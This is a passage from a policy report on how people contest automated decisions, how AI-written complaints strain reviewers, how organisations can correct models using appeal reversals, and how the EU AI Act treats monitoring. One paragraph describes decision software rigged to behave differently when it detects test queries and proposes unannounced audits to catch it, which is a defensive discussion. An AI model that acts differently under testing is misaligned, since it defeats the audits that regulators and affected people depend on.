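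If people stay silent partly because the process seems closed to them, it matters whether giving reasons or allowing an appeal would do more to change that impression. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied the two independently. They recruited 279 English-speaking adults online and kept the 267 who passed at least one of two attention checks. Each participant read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose loan a bank had rejected.

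The researchers randomly varied four features of the story:

- The bank either explained the rejection or only listed the data it had asked for. The explanation gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval.
- The decision was fully automated, or a bank employee checked cases in which the system had low confidence.
- Kim could not contest the decision, could object and send new information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a different person to decide afresh on the same information.
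- The loan was for a house or a holiday.

This made 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions, with about 11 participants each. Participants rated the fairness of the information Kim received and of the procedure, as well as overall fairness, on a scale from −3 to 3.

Explanations made the information seem fairer and accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in those ratings, after allowing for the other features. The chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer and accounted for about 14 percent. Adding an explanation did not noticeably change the effect of the appeal, and the data were about 13 times more likely if it did not change that effect than if it did. Whether the appeal went to the same decision-maker or a new person made no clear difference to the procedure's rating, and neither did the employee's check of the original decision or the purpose of the loan.

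Ratings of the procedure also predicted ratings of overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did. Participants who rated the procedure one point higher typically rated overall fairness 0.87 points higher, compared with 0.27 points for the information. A bank that wants rejected applicants to think it fair therefore seems to gain more from offering a credible appeal than from giving better reasons. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the others, because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations and appeals but not the ratings.

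Participants felt that Kim had little say even with an appeal. The average rating for having a voice in the process rose from −1.84 with no appeal to −0.81 with an objection and −0.65 with a new human decision. Ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed negative. When the researchers asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, including some whose version already had it.

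The results suggest that each right has an effect the other cannot replace, and that neither needs the other to have its effect. But the experiment measured only how fair the process looked to participants. Kim's file contained no mistake for an explanation to reveal, and no participant had to write an appeal, so the experiment could not show whether being given good reasons helps people win appeals.

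A higher fairness rating could even be bad for someone who received a wrong decision, because a convincing explanation might stop her from blaming the bank. Metikoš has a similar worry about explanations that calm people down. The participants were also unlike many of the people who stay silent. All were fluent in English and comfortable with online surveys, 60 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was waiting for the money. Explanations did seem to help those who knew little about AI the most, although the researchers had not planned that test.

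Their preliminary study is more informative about how people would contest a decision. In it, 58 people chose which two of five kinds of explanation would best help someone contest a refused home loan. A combination of factor weights and a counterfactual received 29 percent of the choices, weights alone 21 percent and a counterfactual alone 17 percent. That fits Huang and Grote's doubts about using counterfactuals to find errors. When asked what they themselves would contest, 28 of the 58 named the factors and their weights, and 10 named the use of AI.

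However, Vaccaro and colleagues, in earlier work that Yurrita's team cites, found that none of the appeal designs made people think a decision fairer. Yurrita (2023) later argued, in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, that explanations should also cover why an organisation built and used the system, which would help someone who objects to the use of AI itself. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how the make-up of the group making the decision affects perceived fairness, in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*.

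The loan study could not test whether better reasons lead more people with wrong decisions to appeal, or just lead to more appeals from people whose decisions were right. A field experiment could. A benefits office could randomly send fuller reasons to some people, an easier appeal form to others, and both to a third group, then have reviewers check every decision in the trial.

### Acting for people who do not complain

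Since many people will never object, others have to find errors on their behalf. The 171 French Uber drivers who pooled their testimonies are one example. Advocacy groups can do the same for people who cannot write a complaint, as patient organisations did over Australia's aged care tool. But groups tend to take up their own members' problems, and people with rare illnesses may have no national organisation.

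Staff can be better placed than either, because they see many cases and know the rules. But Services Australia raised its early question about automatic cancellations only with the department that had made the mistaken assumption, so staff also need someone independent to report concerns to.

An ombudsman or regulator can also open an inquiry without a complaint, but it first has to know which systems exist. In the Australian state of New South Wales, public bodies had no express duty to disclose their use of automated decisions, either publicly or in the reasons they gave the people affected. The state's ombudsman therefore commissioned researchers from the ADM+S centre, a university research group, to ask public bodies about their use of automated decisions.

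The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) lists 275 systems in use or planned, 198 in state bodies and 77 in local councils. The survey was voluntary, and the ombudsman did not use his powers of investigation. The researchers' own survey found 213 systems, but some major departments had not answered. The ombudsman then wrote to every department to say he was about to publish the list and ask what was missing, and all of them replied.

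The figure of 275 is itself a minimum. Cyber Daily, a technology news site, reports that only about a quarter of 439 public bodies took part, and that a search of websites, procurement records and other public sources found 702 more possible tools. Of the state's 128 local councils, 35 responded and 14 reported a system. Some officials were reluctant to give details because they feared unwanted scrutiny or calls to stop using a tool. Agencies also sometimes assumed that a system did not count if a human was involved at some point, much as SCHUFA argued that its score was not a decision.

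The survey also helps explain why people stay silent. Agencies had clearly stated in public that they used a system, and how they used it, for very few of the 275. The ombudsman argues that people need this information to consider and exercise their rights of review, and that anyone materially affected by an automated decision is entitled to it in any case.

A list of systems can show where to look first, although, as the ombudsman acknowledges, it does not show whether any of them is wrong. Fewer than half of the systems reported to the researchers had any legal input when they were designed. If lawyers do not check how a rule was turned into software, they can miss an error like the one behind Australia's unlawful payment cancellations. An ombudsman with a few investigators could start with the systems that nobody had checked against the law.

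### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots have made the last stage much easier. Someone who has named a harm and blamed an organisation can now produce a formal complaint in minutes. The essayist Freedman (2026) points out in *Drowning in slop* that regulatory and legal routes are built on the assumption that only a small share of potential users will use them.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan searched for signs of this in 12 countries and found 84 government services in 11 of them with a surge that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Officials made the connection for 58 of the services. Most surges involved longer or more complicated submissions, and 60 percent involved more of them. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025.

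Their method can show that surges are widespread but not how much AI contributed to any of them. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT, and an official who sees more polished letters may give AI too much credit. Individual complaint offices report the same mixture:

- Complaints to the UK's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50 percent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, according to Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*. AI was one suggested cause, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights.
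- Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a surge of complaints that people had compiled with AI, as Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports. The commissioners asked complainants for "something short and to the point".
- A Welsh council noticed more complaints about social services in which people had probably used AI, according to Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*.

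The Irish Ombudsman, by contrast, described an 11 percent rise in 2025 as part of a steady trend and did not mention AI.

The best evidence on who uses AI writing tools comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used word patterns to estimate how much of the text in 687,241 complaints was AI-assisted. The estimate was 15.3 percent in August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. The method also wrongly attributed about 1.5 percent of pre-ChatGPT text to AI.

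In areas where the proportion of people with a degree was below the state median, 19.9 percent of complainants used AI, compared with 17.4 percent elsewhere. This is a hopeful sign, because new technology usually spreads first among the better educated. But the share was only 10.9 percent in less urban areas, compared with 18.2 percent in highly urban ones. These figures describe neighbourhoods, so the AI users in a less educated area may be its graduates. They also cover only people who complained, so they cannot show whether AI led anyone to complain who otherwise would not have.

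AI help may also make a complaint more successful. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) summarises an analysis of the same bureau's data by Shin and Kim, which found that 56 percent of complaints that were probably AI-written won compensation, compared with 37 percent of the others. Early ChatGPT users may have had stronger cases or been more persistent. But when the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints in a follow-up experiment, participants' ratings of the chance of compensation rose from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 7. Better wording alone therefore seems to help. This is good for people who write badly, but it is worrying if wording helps decide who gets compensation. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that Shin and Kim put the AI-written share at only about 5 percent. The difference from Liang's estimate is probably due to method, since Liang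 and colleagues estimated the share of text across all complaints.

Chatbots help less at the first two stages. Daniel could give a chatbot his Robodebt bill and payslips, and it might well spot the averaging. But a rejected applicant who does not know that software ranked her has nothing to give it. If AI mainly helps people who have already noticed a problem, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat's warning about access reforms applies to AI too.

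Much of the extra work falls on reviewers. Some submissions to the German courts ran to more than 4,000 pages, which would take about 67 hours to read at a minute per page. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants in those courts had become more likely to win. Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, argues that AI also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. Buck runs a financial advice group, so he has an interest in fewer complaints, but it is plausible that complaints now take far less time to write than to investigate. If AI doubled the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, insurers would have to review about 470,000 more appeals a year.

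Governments can respond fastest by making it harder to submit anything. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and officials added an obstacle in 14 of the 84 cases. Such measures usually work, but they deter poorer people most, so the people AI recently helped to complain could be the first to give up again. Shorter structured forms and secure digital identity would do less harm but take much longer to introduce. Schmitz and colleagues consider the strain on government moderate so far.

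In 21 of the 84 cases, officials introduced AI tools of their own, usually for a single step. That may be the only practical way to read 4,000 pages, but a machine that sorts or decides complaints can make its own errors. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines AI models that decide consumer complaints about banks. The researchers reworded the complaints and, as a check, changed the facts in some, for example by adding a documented error by the bank, making the customer responsible or multiplying every sum by ten. A sound reviewer should change the remedy when the bank turns out to be at fault, but not when only the spelling or tone differs. Any complaints office could run the same test on its own software before using it.

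## Using appeals to correct a model

When an appeal succeeds, the organisation learns that one decision was wrong. To prevent the same error in later cases, it has to find out why. An appeal can reveal four kinds of fault, and each needs a different correction.

| Fault | Example | What a reversal does | What a correction does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Marta's bank still lists a loan she has moved to another lender | Marta gets her loan | Repairs the process that should close transferred loans in the records |
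| Wrong rule | Robodebt spreads Daniel's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights | Daniel's debt disappears | Stops the use of averages to calculate debts |
| Poor model | A classifier takes Tomáš's kitchen knife for a weapon | The photo returns | Retrains the classifier on more kitchen knives or raises the threshold for removal |
| Facts outside the model | Uber's software has no data on the closed bridge on Samir's route | Samir can drive again | Adds data on road closures, or lets drivers explain before a suspension |

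None of these reversals helps the next person with the same problem.

Misidentifying the cause of an error can make the system worse. Marta's file shows €12,000 of debt, although she owes €6,000. Suppose the bank attributes her rejection to a fault in the model and adds her uncorrected file to the training data as an application it should have approved. The next version will then be slightly more likely to approve loans to people who actually owe €12,000.

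The file alone may not show why a decision was wrong. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, studied appeals by sellers whom a large online shop had blocked. One reviewer screened each appeal, and a second re-examined those the first had rejected. When the second reviewer overturned a rejection, it was often because they had checked something the first had not, such as whether a supplier's invoice was genuine. Overturned cases involved 144 percent more checks on average than upheld ones. The apparent poor judgement was often a lack of information, which retraining a person or a model on the old file would not have supplied.

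### From reversals to a correction

Suppose Marta's bank refused 10,000 loan applications last year and reversed 200 of the refusals on appeal. It could use those reversals to correct its model as follows.

The reviewer first records the cause of every reversal and the evidence that settled it. Suppose that of the 200 reversals, 90 came from wrong data, 50 from facts the model lacked, 30 from a poor prediction and 30 from the reviewer taking a more generous view. The last group needs its own code because a reversal does not always prove an error. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) includes a survey of members of school admission appeal panels. They broadly agreed that an appeal is compelling when the school broke its admissions rules, but they were divided or unsure about less clear-cut cases. In such cases, another panel might have upheld the same refusal, so a bank that trained its model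 on similar reversals would partly be training it on differences between reviewers.

Next, the bank looks for patterns among cases with the same cause. Of the 90 data errors, 56 involve a loan that the customer had moved to another lender.

The bank then compares this number with what it would expect. People who had moved a loan made up 800 of the 10,000 refused applicants (8 percent) but 56 of the 200 reversals (28 percent), which is 3.5 times their share of refusals. They may be better at appealing, perhaps because they have recent loan papers to hand. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to allow for this. If a group is overrepresented among reports by a factor of β, and it reports at most b times as often per case of harm as the average, its risk of harm is at least β / b times the average. So if people who had moved a loan won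 at most 1.25 times as many reversals per wrong refusal as the average, wrong refusals were at least 3.5 / 1.25 = 2.8 times as common among them as among all refused applicants. The bank can't work out b from the reports, so it has to assume a value. But it can ask whether b could plausibly be as high as 3.5, the value at which the reversals would no longer be evidence of a higher risk.

A bank that repeats this comparison every week for dozens of groups will eventually get an alarm by chance. The tests that Dai and colleagues propose require stronger evidence, which keeps the probability of ever wrongly flagging any group below a chosen limit (10 percent in their experiments). They tried the tests on real reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. The test they considered the best compromise between speed and accuracy would have flagged men aged 18 to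 29 in March 2021, after 61 reports.

Nobody had collected reports for their second example, mortgage refusals in 2019, so the researchers simulated which of 183,000 refused applicants would have complained. With the lowest bar, the same test needed between 403 and 638 reports on average to flag a group. Financially healthy applicants in the flagged groups had been refused about 1.7 times as often as average. A faster test sometimes went wrong. In one setting, where applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged had only 5 percent more risk than average.

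These methods need far more reports than some complaint systems receive. New York City received two complaints in two years, too few for any test. The methods can also miss a fault that affects everyone alike, because they test only whether some groups are harmed more than others. The 985 automatic payment cancellations in Australia were all unlawful, so no group of job seekers would have had a higher share of unlawful ones.

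The bank therefore also needs a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, say 300 refusals and 300 approvals. Reviewers should decide each case from the original documents without seeing the score, or they may repeat the model's answer. They should also check the decision against the law and the bank's own policy, since the software may be correctly following a specification that is wrong. If they don't find a particular error among the 300 refusals, it probably affects fewer than 1 percent of all refusals. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the size of the sample. The sample should include approvals because the process that lists some transferred loans twice may drop others, so that some people who owe more than the records show get loans they cannot afford.

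The bank can now repair the process. Before using the new version, the bank should run it on old cases, including those the system decided correctly, to see which results change. This check matters because fixes can introduce new errors, as happened when Australia's employment department fixed two software errors and caused a third.

The bank should then reopen the other 744 refusals of people who had moved a loan, without waiting for them to ask. Fairness is one reason, since these people had the same problem as the 56 who won. Old errors can also affect new decisions if software consults past cases. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested seven language models that decided requests after seeing similar earlier cases, and four of them were pulled towards the recorded outcomes. Changing the outcomes of three earlier cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the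 approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39 percentage points. The effect was still 22 points when the model was told that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria determine the decision, so the bank should correct the old cases rather than rely on a warning.

Some months later, the bank repeats the comparison and draws a new sample. Fewer appeals would be weak evidence that the repair worked, because a longer appeal form would also reduce the number. Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed, along with regular reviews of recurring problems. Outsiders could then see whether an organisation that had reversed the same error 56 times had also fixed its cause.

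### Why appeals alone mislead

A simpler method would be to add every successful appeal to the training data so that the next version of the model learns the pattern. However, people who wrongly receive a loan, a benefit or a job interview do not appeal. If the model learns only from appeals, every correction changes "refuse" to "approve", and wrong approvals go uncorrected even if they become more common. Online platforms in the EU are a partial exception, since people who report a post can object when the platform leaves it up.

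Some groups of wrongly refused people appeal less often than others. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 salaried employees and 1,000 seasonal workers, and that 10 percent of the employees and 2 percent of the seasonal workers appeal successfully. The model receives 100 corrections from the employees and 20 from the seasonal workers. If it misjudges seasonal workers for a reason that doesn't apply to employees, such as treating months without pay as a sign of trouble, the 20 examples may be too few to change that. The next version could be more accurate overall but have a wider gap in accuracy between the two groups.

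Weighting can make up for this. If each correction from an employee counts 10 times and each one from a seasonal worker counts 50 times, both groups contribute 1,000. The method relies on three assumptions:

- The bank knows what share of wrong refusals in each group led to a successful appeal.
- Within each group, the people who appealed resemble those who did not.
- Every kind of wrongly refused applicant has some chance of appealing, because no weight can bring back people who are missing altogether.

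The bank cannot observe what share of its wrong refusals are reversed on appeal. For example, it may know that it refused 5,000 seasonal workers and that 20 appealed successfully, but not how many of the refusals were wrong. If 1,000 were wrong, appeals reversed 2 percent of them, and each correction should count 50 times. If 200 were wrong, appeals reversed 10 percent, and each correction should count only 10 times. Using the wrong weight would make the model too lenient or leave it too strict.

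A random audit can distinguish these situations. If reviewers check 200 of the 5,000 refusals, they should find about 40 errors if there were 1,000 wrong refusals, and about 8 if there were 200. The audit can also show whether the seasonal workers who appealed were unusual, for example in having better records. Appeals are still useful because they supply more examples than a small audit, often with better evidence.

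Audits also depend on assumptions that may not hold. The file may lack documents that reviewers need, as in Medicare Advantage, and the sample may include too few people from small groups. A group that makes up 2 percent of refusals would contribute about six people to a sample of 300, so the bank should draw a separate sample from that group.

Reviewers can find an error in Marta's records, but they cannot know whether she would have repaid a loan, because the bank never gave her one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this as the problem of "selective labels", in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. It cites research showing that testing credit models only on approved applicants gives a false picture of their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. Successful appeals fill in a few of the missing outcomes, but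 probably those of the best-documented applicants. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random share of the people just below its cut-off and seeing how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it would have to accept that chance decided which of them got a loan.

Comparing groups by ethnicity or disability also requires sensitive data that many organisations may not normally use. The AI Act already allowed providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, extends this permission to organisations that use these systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Measuring which groups appeal seems to fit the purpose of detecting bias, though the recital explaining the change does not mention appeals.

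### What people need in order to contest a model

The bank can code reversals by cause only if appeals contain evidence about causes. Three papers from 2026 examine what people would need to provide that evidence. All three argue that a one-off explanation is not enough, but they differ on what should replace it and how much the evidence has to prove.

Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have the data the system used about them, a limited number of "what if" queries to the model, information on whether equally good models disagree about their case, and a chance to add facts. These closely match three of the faults in the table. None would help with a wrong rule, because Freiesleben and colleagues take the organisation's own standards as given and ask only whether it applied them correctly. Daniel's bill followed the Robodebt rule exactly, so he needed a legal argument to contest it.

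Disagreement between models is the least familiar kind of evidence. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Suppose the bank trains 100 versions on the same data, all about equally accurate overall, and 70 would refuse Marta while 30 would approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the versions are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model chosen at random from such a set has a probability of being wrong about the applicant that is at least the smaller of the two shares, here 30%.

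That is a good reason to look at Marta's application again, but it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since the 70 versions that refused her could be right. The measure can also miss errors that all the versions share. If the bank's record lists her loan twice, all 100 versions might refuse her and the limit would be zero. The proof assumes that the data are correct, so she needs to see her record in any case.

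Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. They ask only for enough to trigger a review, which means showing a serious possibility of error. Freiesleben and colleagues look for grounds that should lead an organisation to reverse its decision. Disagreement between models seems to fit the lower standard better, while proof that the record is wrong and that the right data would change the result can meet the higher one.

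For mistakes in the record, Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data and asking them to confirm it, which is simpler than any explanation. Facts outside the model are harder to handle. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible, but a bank has no tested formula for most extra facts. If Marta adds a signed contract for a year's work, she has to persuade an employee that it makes repayment more likely, so the result is negotiated.

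The papers differ more sharply over who should query the model. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, since someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private data. They also doubt that most people would know what to ask. In their example, a model predicts that a vegan patient has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He has to know quite a lot about iron and fatigue to see this. Huang and Grote would therefore provide case workers who have expertise in the field, the law and statistics, and they admit that this is expensive.

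Stewart would let people run the tests themselves without a lawyer. They would have 30 days to request access to the version of the model that decided their case, and up to 50 queries. A standard set of 10 to 15 would check for the effects of characteristics such as sex and age, leaving the rest for the person's own suspicions. Stewart also proposes exact thresholds. A person would have grounds for appeal if a change that should not matter did any of the following:

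- It turned a rejection into an acceptance, or the reverse.
- It moved them by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking, or by more than 5 if they were already close to the cut-off.
- It formed part of a pattern of at least three changes whose effects match a known kind of discrimination.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, though she does not win automatically.

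An employer could cheat by making the software behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced audits by regulators and a duty to record whether the system handles test queries differently from real ones. Organisations would keep logs for three years. These logs could also help them correct the model by showing which changes altered the result, even for people who never appealed.

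Stewart uses the collection of 168 legal disputes to support the case for testing. People who had access to evidence about the system won about 94 percent of the time, whether or not they had a detailed explanation. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access to that evidence lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, and selection also affects these figures.

Freiesleben and colleagues find that counterfactual explanations reveal only an error somewhere among similar cases. Huang and Grote think such an explanation can be enough to demand a review, for example if a rejected applicant learns that she would have had an interview had she been white, with everything else unchanged. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote also worry, like Metikoš, that the organisation will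 choose a harmless explanation. To rule out discrimination, the organisation would have to check every combination of protected characteristics, since a model may treat white men better without favouring white people or men in general. Three characteristics with two values each give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

All these proposals cost money. Stewart would give full access in fields such as hiring, credit, housing, health care and criminal justice, and less access for matters such as content moderation. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organisation that cannot afford to support people's objections should perhaps not automate the decision.

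### Little evidence from practice

There is little field evidence that complaint data improve the systems people complain about. The repairs to Meta's health classifier and the American insurer's date-reading software were single corrections, and the evidence for each comes from the organisation itself or an inspector's short account. None of the sources discussed here compares a decision system before and after it learned systematically from appeals.

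The closest thing to such evidence is a study of blocked sellers by Du and colleagues. They used past disagreements between the two reviewers to improve software that predicts the second reviewer's decision. A language model that saw only the new case agreed with the second reviewer 70.8 percent of the time. Agreement fell to 63.0 percent when the model also saw similar past cases as plain text, but rose to 95.8 percent when the researchers instead coded each past case by the evidence, the reviewers' checks and their conclusions. The best version could also ask for more information, which counted as correct if the second reviewer had relied on checks that the software could not make.

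The study covered just over 260 cases, 136 of them from live use, and these percentages come from a test on a fifth of the rest, or about 25 cases. The fall from 70.8 to 63.0 percent could be 17 correct answers out of 24 and 17 out of 27, which is hardly a difference. The live results are more convincing. In its first four weeks, beginning in January 2026, the software matched the reviewer in 132 of 136 cases and never recommended reinstating a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked. These results support coding reversals by cause, but the software only helps to decide appeals, and the study does not show that the shop blocked fewer honest sellers in the first place.

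A laboratory experiment comes closer to correcting the original system. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes software that recommends medical treatments by weighing arguments for and against each one. All patients share the same arguments and weights, so changing a weight also changes later recommendations. The researchers adjusted the weights until the recommendations for one patient were right, and results for the whole dataset improved enough to beat every other method that used the same language model. They had deliberately picked a version with middling performance, which left room for improvement, and they knew the right answers in advance. A change based on one unusual patient could just as easily make other recommendations worse, so a hospital would still need to test it on old cases.

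### What the AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after release. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The monitoring is meant to identify whether the system needs immediate corrective or preventive action, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

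Neither provision mentions complaints or appeals, so the Act does not expressly require providers to use them. But reversed decisions are data about the system's performance, and a provider that ignored hundreds it had received would struggle to show that its monitoring is systematic. The provider could reply that monitoring only has to be proportionate to the risks, and that it already measures accuracy in other ways.

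A provider has to monitor whether its system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, which is a narrower task than correcting every recurring error. A credit model could meet all of these requirements even if Marta's bank gave it the wrong debts. The Platform Work Directive goes further for app workers, since it can require a platform to change its software after a decision infringes a worker's rights.

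Unless the bank built the model itself, the bank also holds the evidence from appeals while another company, the provider, has to do the monitoring. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and inform the provider "where relevant", so the bank judges whether to report a reversed refusal. Complaints under Article 85 go to the supervisory authority, so the provider may not hear about them either.

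Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the monitoring duty in Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Credit scoring and hiring systems are in a different category, and the requirements their providers would monitor them against start only in December 2027, so the duty can have little effect on them before then.

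The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans by February 2026, with a list of what each plan must contain. The Digital Omnibus dropped that obligation. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The template could include appeals, reversals and their causes among the data to collect, but providers would be free to leave them out.
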